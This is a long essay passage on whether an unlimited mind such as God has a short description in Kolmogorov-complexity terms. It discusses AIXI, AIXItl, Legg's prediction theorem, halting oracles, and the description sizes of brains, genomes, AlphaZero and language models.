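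That leaves the term "reasoning mind" with only one use, for God, and defining a word used only once takes at least as many bits as it saves. A theist could try to use the term again, for instance to explain the constants of physics. To save any bits there, the theist would have to say which constants an unlimited mind would choose, or at least would be likely to choose.

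## Unlimited intelligence has a short formula but no program

A theist wouldn't need a basic term for "mind" if unlimited reasoning had a short definition in ordinary mathematics. Marcus Hutter came close to giving one in 2000 with AIXI, whose definition fits on one line. AIXI is the strongest counterexample to Alexander's view that very capable minds take a lot of information to specify.

### The formula

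AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, and the world returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible before its last step, *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this rule for choosing the action at step *k*:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

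Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of a program *q* that is ℓ(q) bits long. This is the halving rule of Solomonoff induction.
- The last sum covers every program *q* that would print these observations and rewards if the computer U ran it with these actions as input. Each program is a possible world, and a program that contradicts what has already happened drops out.
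- The square brackets contain the total reward from now until step *m*.
- The alternating "max" and Σ are the planning. AIXI assumes that it will choose its best action at each of its own turns, and it averages over everything the world might send back.
- "arg max" picks out the action with which the best plan begins.

Suppose AIXI has one step left and can press a left or a right button. Only two programs still fit its history. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, and a 12-bit program does the opposite. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), so AIXI assigns the shorter program four times the probability of the longer one and presses the left button.

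The real calculation covers infinitely many programs and every plan up to step *m*, but the formula stays the same length. Written out in full, with a definition of U, it would probably take a few thousand bits, compared with the 8×10^13 bits that Alexander gives for GPT-5. Hutter argues that AIXI could learn any task that can be learned, and probably better than any other unbiased agent. He sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour shouldn't have a simple description, since repeating the rule *z* → *z*² + *c* produces endlessly detailed fractals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. However, even an "unbiased" AIXI depends on the choice of reference language, and a bad choice can make it useless.

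In an online argument about God, one forum writer objected that any hypothesis involving a mind must be complicated. Another answered that "AIXI is very easy to specify", and argued that anyone who accepts electromagnetism, with its partial differential equations, should also accept an ideal agent built from decision theory.

### What the formula leaves out

An opponent in that discussion would accept ideal agents only if their goals were simple too. AIXI's formula contains no goal beyond collecting reward, which comes from the world. A creator who exists before any world would need its own goal, and the description of the creator would have to include that goal.

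As with the witch and her sequence, an agent who wants exactly our laws of physics takes more bits to describe than the laws alone. A theist can avoid this only by giving the agent a shorter goal, such as goodness, from which the laws would follow. The opponent thought moral perfection was about as complicated as a human mind. Another writer thought it might have a simple mathematical core, but nobody has found one.

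AIXI also begins with almost no knowledge. Hutter imagines a walking robot with AIXI for a brain and says that without a teacher it would run out of battery. AIXI can also take only the actions on its list. A mind without limits is supposed to be unlimited in what it can know, work out and do, and AIXI comes close only in what it can work out.

Even there, AIXI has a gap because it considers only worlds that a program can generate or approximate from below, a class that excludes AIXI itself. Its hypotheses may therefore not include a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI agents that meet are not guaranteed to learn to predict one another. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a "reflective" version, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed so that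 the agent belongs to the same class as the worlds it considers. That version still assumes unlimited computing.

### Why no computer can run it

The last sum in the formula is the first problem, because computing it requires finding every program that would print a certain string. Some programs print it at once, some after a trillion years, and some run forever without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem).

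A computer can still approach the answer from below by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight whenever that program finishes printing the string (Leike and Hutter, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, 2015). The total rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no program, however clever, can compute AIXI's actions. Suppose one could. Someone could then use it to write a second program, which simulates a world that computes in advance what AIXI would do. This world gives no reward as long as the agent does exactly that, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else. AIXI gives every computable world some positive weight, including this one, whose weight we can call *w*. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, it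 learns to expect almost none from its present course, and eventually it expects less than *w*. But departing from that course would bring the full reward in this world, so a departure is worth at least *w*. AIXI would therefore depart from the actions the first program computed for it, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions correctly.

Some incomputable problems are harder than others, and logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. Even with this device, nobody could always determine whether a program stops on every possible input, because there are infinitely many inputs to check. That would take a stronger oracle, which determines whether programs that use the first oracle will stop. Each level of the hierarchy needs a stronger oracle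 than the one below.

The lowest incomputable level that matters here is "limit computable", written Δ⁰₂. A halting oracle is enough to solve a problem at this level. An ordinary computer can also guess at the answer and keep revising, and after finitely many revisions it will have settled on the truth or be getting as close as we like. It just can't tell us when. Leike and Hutter think that an ideal agent should be no worse than this, since otherwise no real computer could even approach it. They found these upper limits:

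| Version of AIXI | Always takes the best action | Accepts slightly less than the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, endless future | Δ⁰₄ | Δ⁰₃ |
| Original definition, fixed lifetime | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |
| Revised definition, endless future | Δ⁰₃ | Δ⁰₂ |

Ties are one difficulty. If a computer can only approximate the values of two actions, it may never find out whether they are exactly equal or differ very slightly. An agent that accepts a small loss doesn't need to know, which brings the problem down one level.

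The other difficulty is that the original definition counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then nothing forever, the original AIXI takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter revised the definition to count every reward received, which makes AIXI choose the more sensible action and also lowers its level of incomputability by one. Hutter had earlier described AIXI as limit computable. The later work proves this only for agents that accept slightly less than the best, and some of those agents are still not limit computable under the original definition with an endless future.

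AIXI's formula is still much more precise than the phrase "mind without limits", because once someone has fixed U, *m* and a rule for breaking ties, it determines what the agent would do in every situation. But nobody could use the formula as a schematic to build or simulate the agent. When no program exists, mathematicians count the Kolmogorov complexity as infinite.

A theist can fairly answer that the limit-computable version does have a short program, in a looser sense. Its guesses converge on nearly ideal behaviour, and a God with endless time could wait for them to converge. But a program that stops and gives an answer would also need a rule for how long to wait. For some choices of U, no computable rule exists, because it would make the nearly ideal agent computable, and Leike and Hutter prove that it isn't.

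### Trying every program

Hutter also designed an agent that a computer could run in principle. It is called AIXItl, after its limits on time, *t*, and length, *l*. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes how it works:

1. Go through every possible mathematical proof up to some length. Keep each program that comes with a proof that it never overestimates the reward its advice will bring.
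2. Discard the programs longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs for up to *t* units of time. Each one recommends an action and estimates the future reward.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, see what happens and go back to the third instruction.

Hutter proves that AIXItl does at least as well, measured by these guaranteed estimates, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Yet its own code is tiny, because it consists of fixed instructions and the three limits, and even a huge limit takes few bits to write down. For example, 8×10^13 takes only 47 bits. If a program as long as GPT-5's file had the necessary proof, a program of perhaps a few thousand bits could match it.

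This is a serious problem for Alexander's assumption that more capable things have longer schematics. But the proof requirement weakens the example, because nobody has such a proof for GPT-5 or anything like it. Hutter admits that some programs may give excellent advice without being able to justify it in reasonable time. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), proofs that AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits rise also depend on the strength of its system of logic.

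Such short code has an enormous running time, about *t*·2^*l* for every action. If *l* is 400 bits, which is only 50 characters of program text, there are about 2^400, or 2.6×10^120, strings of that length. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the whole universe could have performed about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang. Even if AIXItl ran each 50-character program for a single operation, choosing one action would take more operations than Lloyd's estimate. Checking the proofs beforehand would take even longer.

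Working approximations have to give up most of this generality. By 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others had built one that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. It used a data-compression method instead of searching all programs, and sampled possible futures instead of examining every one. Hutter considers intelligence simple in theory but agrees that a practical system should start with special-purpose methods, probably many of them, to save computation.

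### Short descriptions that take long to unfold

In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett (not the Michael Timothy Bennett who studied weak hypotheses) proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program, or from one almost as short. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips are shallow too, since their shortest program contains the flips and copies them out. A complete table of perfect chess moves seems very deep, because the rules are short but nobody knows a quick way to compute the table from them.

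Hutter gives the example of RSA encryption, which scrambles a message using the product of two large prime numbers. The product determines the primes, so a short program can unscramble the message by trying every possible factor. AIXI would need very little information to learn to do this, but an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to finish the search. Hutter regards separating the information a task requires from the computing time it requires as one of the main ideas behind his theory.

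If unlimited intelligence resembles AIXItl, it is simple and extraordinarily deep. Alexander would then be right that getting from the phrase to the mind takes a vast amount of something, but that something would be time, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

We could count running time as well as length. Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds one bit to a program's length each time its running time doubles. This removes AIXItl's advantage. Trying all programs of *l* bits multiplies the running time by 2^l, which adds *l* bits, about as many as it takes to write out the best *l*-bit program. On Levin's measure, the 400-bit search comes to at least 400 bits, and matching a program of 8×10^13 bits comes to at least 8×10^13 bits.

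Levin's measure suits computers, where a longer computation uses more energy and money. It's less clear why it should apply to a God who exists before there are any clocks. But a theist who ignores computing time for God has to ignore it for every rival hypothesis too, including a short program that runs through all possible worlds.

### Legg's theorem

AIXItl has limits on length and time, and a mind without limits should have neither. In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved that no single program can be free of both limits, even if it only has to predict the next bit in a sequence.

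In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits, guesses the next bit, and always stops. There is no limit on the time or memory it may use. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right, regardless of earlier mistakes.

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any predictor *p* and build a sequence that always does the opposite, as Putnam did. At each step, show *p* the sequence so far and write down the bit it doesn't guess. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence.
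2. This sequence is hardly more complex than *p*. A program for it consists of *p* and a short instruction to run *p*, flip the answer and repeat. If the instruction takes *c* bits, the complexity of the sequence is at most K(*p*) + *c*.
3. Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn its own opposite, so the opposite must have complexity greater than *n*. By the second step, K(*p*) + *c* is also greater than *n*, so K(*p*) is greater than *n* − *c*.

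The sequences that defeat simple predictors are simple themselves:

| Predictor | Sequence it never gets right |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 11111111… |
| Repeat the last bit (start by guessing 0) | 10101010… |
| Repeat the bit two places back (guess 0 for the first two) | 11001100… |

The rule "repeat the last bit" learns the all-ones sequence that defeats "always 0", and repeating the bit two places back also learns 101010. But each improved predictor still fails on the sequence made by flipping its own predictions. The constant *c*, the number of bits needed to do the flipping, doesn't depend on the predictor. If *c* is 500, a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must be at least 999,500 bits long. Making the predictor guess at random doesn't help, as Putnam's argument showed.

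Legg extends Putnam's argument by showing how the program's length has to grow. For each extra bit of complexity that a predictor can handle in every case, its program must be about one bit longer. For prediction, at least, Alexander's claim that more capable minds take more to specify is a theorem. No finite program can predict without limit. Legg argues that the result also applies to agents that choose actions, since they have to predict what their actions will do.

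### What the extra bits are for

Legg also shows that a predictor needs little more than *n* bits. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing for ever, rather than halting or running on without printing. The predictor stores *h* and uses it as follows.

The predictor guesses the bit after the first *k* by running all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 bits. It then finds one whose first *k* bits match the sequence so far and copies that program's next bit. If matching programs differ on the next bit, it uses whichever program comes first in a fixed order. Once *k* is large enough, only the endless programs ever print that much. There are finitely many of them, so the first *k* bits are eventually enough to distinguish the right sequence from all the others.

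Fewer than 2^(n+1) programs have *n* bits or fewer, so writing down *h* takes at most *n* + 1 bits, plus about 2 log₂(*n* + 1) to mark where the number ends. For *n* = 1,000 that comes to 1,021 bits, plus the fixed instructions. So this predictor consists almost entirely of a single number, which gives how many programs run for ever. Without it, the predictor couldn't determine whether to keep waiting for a program that has produced no output. Legg points out that a predictor can't get this information from the sequence alone, so someone has to put it in at the start.

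Most predictors of this kind would also be impossible to recognise. Legg proves that, in any consistent system of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular program learns every sequence up to a given level of complexity once that level is high enough. The argument resembles Berry's paradox. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. The predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts Legg's theorem that its shortest description is long. He estimates that this kind of proof becomes impossible at around 1,000 bits.

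### What the theorem leaves open

Legg's result concerns the worst case, because the predictor has to learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. One example is a million coin flips followed by endless zeros. No program much shorter than a million bits will print this sequence, but a predictor that always guesses 0 learns it. It gets about half of the first million bits wrong and then makes no more mistakes.

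A more important limit is that sequences which need a long predictor are almost impossible to compute. Legg describes one fixed predictor that handles all the others. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps, then predicts the next bit with the first program in its list whose output matches the bits seen so far. It eventually learns any sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough *n*. By the 400th bit, that allowance is larger than Lloyd's estimate for the whole history of the universe.

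So a single short program could, given enough time, learn to predict any sequence that a physical computer is ever likely to print. The long predictors are needed only for sequences that no one could produce in practice. If GPT-5 ran without randomness and its program took 8×10^13 bits, the short predictor would have to read at least that many bits of GPT-5's output before it could test the right program, but its own code would stay short.

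Legg's theorem therefore helps Alexander less than it seems to. It shows that no program can be a predictor without limits, but it doesn't show that a mind far beyond any human or existing AI needs a long program. A theist who accepted a God that could, given unlimited time, outthink any physical being could still hope for a short description. But theists usually insist that God has no limits, because they think a limit would need explaining.

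### A mind that no program can reproduce

The theist's best reply is that God is not a program. An all-knowing mind would know whether a program stops without having to run it. The halting problem restricts machines that work things out step by step, and Legg's theorem covers only computable predictors.

This reply came up in *i would like to try double crux*, an online debate between an Eastern Orthodox believer and an atheist. The atheist argued that an omniscient God would be a halting oracle and so couldn't appear on any list of programs. A program could only approximate God, and better approximations would have to contain more digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program made of random bits will stop. The constant's first *n* binary digits settle the halting problem for every program of up to *n* bits, and no program much shorter than *n* bits can print them. The atheist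 concluded that the God hypothesis is infinitely long and that even aliens pretending to be God would be more probable.

The believer answered that a theory can say God knows everything without listing what God knows, just as a theory of an infinite universe needn't be infinitely long. The sentence can indeed be short. But an infinite universe can count as short on the program measure because a short program can generate it, whereas no program can generate all of the oracle's answers.

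The atheist's approximations do get longer without limit, but slowly. Suppose we want to know which of 1,000 programs will stop. If we know that exactly 613 of them do, we can run all 1,000 in parallel until 613 have stopped, and the rest never will. Storing that count takes only 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for storing a separate answer for each program. For all programs of up to 400 bits, about 401 bits are enough to answer more than 10^120 such questions. On Alexander's measure, a being that knew all those answers could be far simpler than GPT-5. It would also be far deeper, because computing the answers from the 401 bits could take longer than any limit we could compute from the length of the programs.

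A prior over programs gives an uncomputable mind probability zero. Taken as a belief, this is dogmatic, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. If a voice from the sky answered a million halting questions correctly, someone with this prior would still be certain that it wasn't an oracle.

The same prior would predict quite well. The million answers follow from a count of about 20 bits, the number of questions, and a fixed set of instructions. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run either, would therefore make only a few mistakes before predicting the voice's answers correctly. Yudkowsky defends the prior along these lines in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), an online discussion. He says that Solomonoff's distribution is meant to do better than any computable way of assigning probabilities, not to assume that the universe is computable. On this reading,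 the zero is no evidence against an uncomputable God, because the method was designed to compare predictions and not to decide what exists.

A theist might change the reference computer. In a discussion of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter suggests that if physics turned out to allow an uncomputable device, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever the device produced. We could likewise add a halting oracle to the reference computer. A mind that answers every halting question about ordinary programs would then have a short program and a positive prior.

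But that mind would still have a limit. The new computer can run programs that consult the oracle, and the oracle can't determine in general whether those programs will stop. Legg's proof also still works when the predictors and sequences both use the oracle. A stronger oracle removes this limit but introduces another, and this happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

Giving weight to everything that has a short definition, whether or not a machine can produce it, doesn't solve the problem either. The argument that opened the 2009 discussion shows that no prior with a short definition can reward every short definition, if definitions that mention the prior are included. For any exactly defined prior that is supposed to do this, there is a first string to which it gives a probability below one in 2^1,000,000. If the prior has a short definition, that description of the string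 is also short, so the prior should have given the string much more weight.

So a theist can reject the zero prior, since it comes from a decision about which hypotheses to include. But rejecting it doesn't give God a high prior. Each stronger computer gives positive weight only to minds it can compute, and a mind that none of them can compute has no program whose length we could measure.

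## What the sizes of brains, genomes and AI models show

Nobody has written a program for a mind without limits, so Alexander argues from minds whose descriptions people can measure. By his figures, simulating the brain of a nematode, a worm about a millimetre long, takes a few hundred kilobytes, and simulating a human brain would take gigabytes or terabytes. GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, takes about 100 megabytes, and GPT-5 takes about 10 terabytes. He thinks that if weak minds take megabytes and strong ones take terabytes, the strongest possible mind is unlikely to fit in 19 bytes.

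But the length of a working file gives only a maximum for Kolmogorov complexity, and his conclusion needs a minimum. The figures support him only if nobody could describe these minds much more briefly. AI that plays board games does have a much shorter description, but much of the length seems unavoidable for AI that knows a lot about the world.

### Worms, mice and language models

The nematode figure is reasonable for the worm's wiring. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* uses a model with 302 neurons and 6,702 synapses (connections) between them. Identifying a neuron takes 9 bits, so each synapse needs 18 bits to identify the two neurons it connects and perhaps another 32 for its strength. The total is about 335,000 bits, or 42 kilobytes, and including the neurons' electrical properties could easily raise it to a few hundred kilobytes.

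However, the file doesn't yet give us a nematode's mind. That model's makers tested it on four scenarios, such as crawling forwards, by stimulating certain neurons and checking whether the right ones responded. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews more ambitious attempts. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, can simulate basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or to follow chemicals and temperatures. A newer model, BAAIWorm, adds simple sensing and realistic zigzag movement.

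The wiring alone doesn't describe everything that affects the worm's neural signals. Researchers have direct electrical measurements for only a few of its ion channels, which control the currents in its cells, and have to borrow the rest from other species. One team stimulated neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. A complete file would therefore be longer, but nobody knows by how much. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) still lists the lack of complete biological data among the main barriers to simulating nervous systems.

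Lifelike behaviour doesn't show that a file is complete. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a nematode's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, although nematodes have no legs. A count of the bits needed to describe this creature would have to include the trained network, because the worm's wiring couldn't control the legs without it.

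Larger brains fit Alexander's pattern less well. Zanichelli's team estimates that simulating a mouse's brain takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, at 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would take 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, far more than Alexander suggests. The mouse brain's file would also be not much smaller than GPT-5's, although a mouse can't write an essay or prove a theorem. The size of a brain's file also depends enormously on how much detail it keeps. A full set of microscope images of the mouse's brain, detailed enough to trace its wiring, would take about a million terabytes.

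GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. At 32 bits each they take up 468 megabytes, so Alexander's 100 megabytes is about right only if each parameter takes one byte. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated it by asking models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. GPT-5 scored 76.5%, which suggests about 2 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. At 16 bits per parameter, which is common, that is about 4 terabytes, with a range of 1.2 to 12.6. Alexander's 10 terabytes is plausible, though towards the top of this range.

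### A Go player from a short recipe

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes how this kind of training takes a network from random play to superhuman play:

1. Fill the network with random-looking numbers, which a short routine generates from a starting number called a seed.
2. Have the network play against itself, with a search through possible continuations improving on its first choice of move.
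3. Adjust the network so that its first choices come closer to the moves the search preferred.
4. Repeat with the improved network.

Suppose the finished Go network has 25 million parameters of 32 bits each. Its file is 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits. If training is deterministic, so that the same instructions always give the same result, anyone with the rules of Go, the learning code and the seed can reproduce the file exactly. The rules and code might take 100 kilobytes and the seed 64 bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the network is then at most about 800,000 bits, a thousandth of the size of its file.

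Real training isn't always deterministic. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, which changes the rounding and eventually the weights. The recipe would have to fix the order or record the differences to reproduce the exact file, but neither is necessary if someone only wants an equally good Go player.

Making the player stronger barely lengthens its description. Going from a million practice games to a billion adds three zeros to the recipe, and specifying a larger network means changing a few other numbers. Adding another game also requires little extra description. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that the same framework works for chess, shogi and many other board games, and that only the rules and the format of the network's inputs and outputs have to change. In these cases Alexander is wrong to expect a more capable mind to have a much longer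 schematic.

AlphaZero seems to have learned a lot, even though its training recipe is short. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kolmogorov complexity misses this learning because it ignores computing time. Someone who has to choose a move this minute can't wait through thousands of hours of training, so they need the weights, not just the recipe. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the length of the program that best captures the patterns in some data within a fixed amount of computing.

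One of their experiments shows a program getting shorter as it gains computing power. It used a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, with a simple rule that set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the row many steps later. Those that predicted it directly improved with more computing power, and their estimated description length grew as they apparently learned more of the shapes that move and collide along the row. Networks that worked out the intermediate steps did worse until they had enough computing power. Then they suddenly did better and their description length dropped sharply, probably because they had learned just the simple rule.

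The experiment started from a short rule that could generate all the right answers. A theist could see the experiment as a small model of God, who needs no shortcuts because God has unlimited time. But Finzi and colleagues think cases with such a short rule are unusual. They expect that with natural data and realistic amounts of computing, extra computing will usually reveal more structure and make the best program longer.

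### Why facts take up space

A language model's recipe has to include its training text, which is usually much longer than the model. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 16 bits, so there are about 320 bits of text per parameter. Each parameter takes 16 or 32 bits, so the recipe is ten or twenty times longer than the model.

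Compressing the training text shortens it, but the result can still be longer than the model's parameters. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) tested models with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens. They compressed the training text using each model's own predictions as it learned. The compressed text still took more bits than the parameters stored at 32 bits each, and much of it encoded details that no model could have predicted. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the extra bits used to encode the text while a model is still learning limit how many bits its parameters need, although the meaning of the limit depends on whether training is deterministic.

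Qiu's team then found a way to avoid recording the text. A "student" model generates many candidate passages from a known seed. A "teacher" model, which has been trained on real text, picks one for the student to learn from, and the code records only its number. When the two models make similar predictions, the teacher usually picks an early candidate, whose number takes few bits to record. Someone with the student's starting state and the list of numbers can repeat the training without the teacher.

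This brought language models down to about 1 bit per parameter. For a fixed level of performance, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones, partly because their codes take more computing to decode. If GPT-5 has 2 trillion parameters and would also compress to 1 bit each, its code would be 2×10^12 bits, or 250 gigabytes. That is a fortieth of Alexander's figure but still 13 billion times the 152 bits of "mind without limits". This estimate is a large extrapolation, since the tests only went up to models of around a billion parameters, and the code describes a student model that imitates the original, not the original itself.

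Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a parameter can hold by training models of different sizes on random data, which has no patterns to learn. The amount each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports an earlier result of 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times during training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in 96 training runs with random labels. The figure depends on the task and the training, but even at 3.6 bits, more than three-quarters of a 16-bit parameter holds no memorised information.

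These measurements also give Alexander the minimum he needs, at least for knowledge. Li uses the example of the year an institution opened. If it could be any of about 500 years, the answer takes about 9 bits, and better reasoning won't reveal it. A million unrelated dates like this take about 9 million bits on average, however clever the model's design. A mind that knows everything has to know all such facts, so its description must contain either the facts or something from which the mind can work them out.

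### The same reasoning from a smaller model

Reasoning seems to need far less space than facts, and the space it needs has been shrinking. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used five standard tests to compare ability relative to size in language models released since 2023 whose weights anyone can download. The best ratio doubled about every 3.3 months, so a model half the size could match the leading one about three months later. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) notes that the trend is based on 29 models, and Xiao's team warns that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

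Li checked whether factual knowledge followed the same trend, using 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If it did, scores on the factual questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of equal size. The actual rise was 0.13 points, which could easily have been chance. When building the test, Li dropped questions that a smaller reference model answered and a larger one missed. This accounts for part of the close link between size and score, but it wouldn't obviously hide an improvement over time.

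As an example of progress in reasoning, Li says that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion in 2023. The smaller model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a tiny fraction of Alexander's 10 terabytes. But if the required size halved every 3.3 months, the model should have become more than a thousand times smaller in three years, not ten times, so either the example is cautious or the trend is slower than the five tests suggested. The trend can't continue for long in any case, because at that rate 7 billion parameters would shrink to one after nine years.

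For Alexander's argument, this means that the size of GPT-5's file is a poor guide to how many bits its reasoning needs. A large part of the file may hold facts about people, places and books, and engineers may still find shorter ways to store the rest. But even the smallest models in these comparisons are millions of times larger than a few hundred bits, so the comparisons don't show that a program that short could reason well.

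### Genomes

Genomes are another kind of short recipe. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to store, so the whole genome takes 775 megabytes. Simulating the adult brain would take more than a million times as much memory, if it needed memory at the same rate as simulating a mouse brain. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections one by one, and must instead contain rules by which a brain grows and then learns, much as the Go program's code contains rules for training a network.

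The nematode's genome has about 100 million letters and takes up 25 megabytes. That is much more than Alexander's file for its brain, because the genome also encodes muscles, a gut and the rest of the body. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the nematode's, but the human brain has more than 280 million times as many neurons. An onion's genome is about five times as long as ours. Much of the DNA in large genomes is repetitive, so these lengths, too, are only upper bounds on the instructions an organism needs, but they don't suggest that a more intelligent animal needs much longer instructions.

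The genome is an incomplete recipe in two ways. First, it does nothing without an egg cell, and a human embryo also needs a womb, so a full count would have to include both. Second, the genome may describe the ability to learn, but most of what an adult knows comes from years of seeing, listening and reading. This comparison is probably the most useful one for theists, and forecasters have used it in arguments about AI, but it supports only the claim that a learner can be described briefly, not that a mind that already knows everything can be.

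Simulating evolution could shorten the description further. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates 10^44 organisms (one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete, and prints the winner after a set number of generations. The winner's Kolmogorov complexity can't exceed the length of that program, however intricate the organism. A million random changes to the winner would sharply raise its complexity, because a description would have to list them. But they would almost certainly make the organism worse, so added complexity doesn't by itself make a mind more capable.

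### Finding one mind among all of them

Alexander's program that runs all other programs is the extreme case of a short recipe, since its few instructions eventually produce every mind that a computer could simulate. In the Astral Codex Ten post on the mathematical universe, Alexander counts only the complexity of a theory's starting laws against it, and by that standard the program is a very simple theory.

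As before, the difficulty is picking out the mind we want. There are 2^L possible programs of L bits, so a number that identifies one of them takes L bits. For a program as long as Alexander's file for GPT-5, that number would be as long as the file itself.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to places. A program for the laws of physics might take 500 bits, and running it would produce the whole universe. A program that printed only the Earth would have to be longer, because it would also have to specify where the Earth is. If there were 10^24 planets, picking one would take about 80 bits. But if the program also produced every possible outcome of every chance event, as in some interpretations of quantum mechanics, picking out our own history would take another bit for each event that could equally well have gone either way. He thinks specifying our Earth could then take about as many bits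 as listing the positions of all its atoms.

This makes it look as if knowing everything takes a shorter program than knowing a lot. A mind that could run the laws of physics to the end would contain every fact about every planet, and its program might be only a little longer than the laws. But to tell us when a certain museum opened, it would have to find the Earth and our version of history among all the others. If the world has only one history and chance events are truly random, the facts can't be worked out from the laws, and the mind would also need a record of how each chance event turned out.

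Yudkowsky also imagines a 400-bit program that produces a civilisation spanning many galaxies, with unlimited time to do science. A single human brain would take far more bits to specify, yet the civilisation would be much more powerful. The civilisation still couldn't solve every problem, since it couldn't predict what some programs of about 400 bits would do.

An address can be short if the mind we want has a property that a program can test for. "The best Go player among all programs of up to a million bits, with a trillion steps for each move" is a short description, because a computer could run the tournament and find the winner. The same method works for finding mathematical proofs, because a simple program can check them. It doesn't work for a mind that knows when every museum opened, because the test would need a list of the right answers. There is also no test for a mind without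 limits. A computer can check only finitely many answers in any finite time, and any program that passed would still have questions it couldn't answer, as Legg's theorem guarantees for prediction. A theist can describe God as the mind that would pass every test, but that only specifies what the mind has to achieve and doesn't give a computer any way to find it.

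## Forecasts that assume intelligence is compact

Alexander thought his argument didn't affect forecasts of superintelligent AI, because they describe minds made of matter and don't depend on a perfect mind being simple. But forecasters who expect a single discovery to bring very fast progress usually rely on a related claim, that the essential part of intelligence has a short working description. As with the theist's claim, a short phrase may describe something that takes a long program to specify.

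### A theory or a box of tools

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár ask how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as results in physics do. They call this the "intelligibility" of intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, expected it to be high, saying that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the breakthroughs. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold the opposite view, that the mind is like a Swiss army knife, with separate tools that evolution added for different problems.

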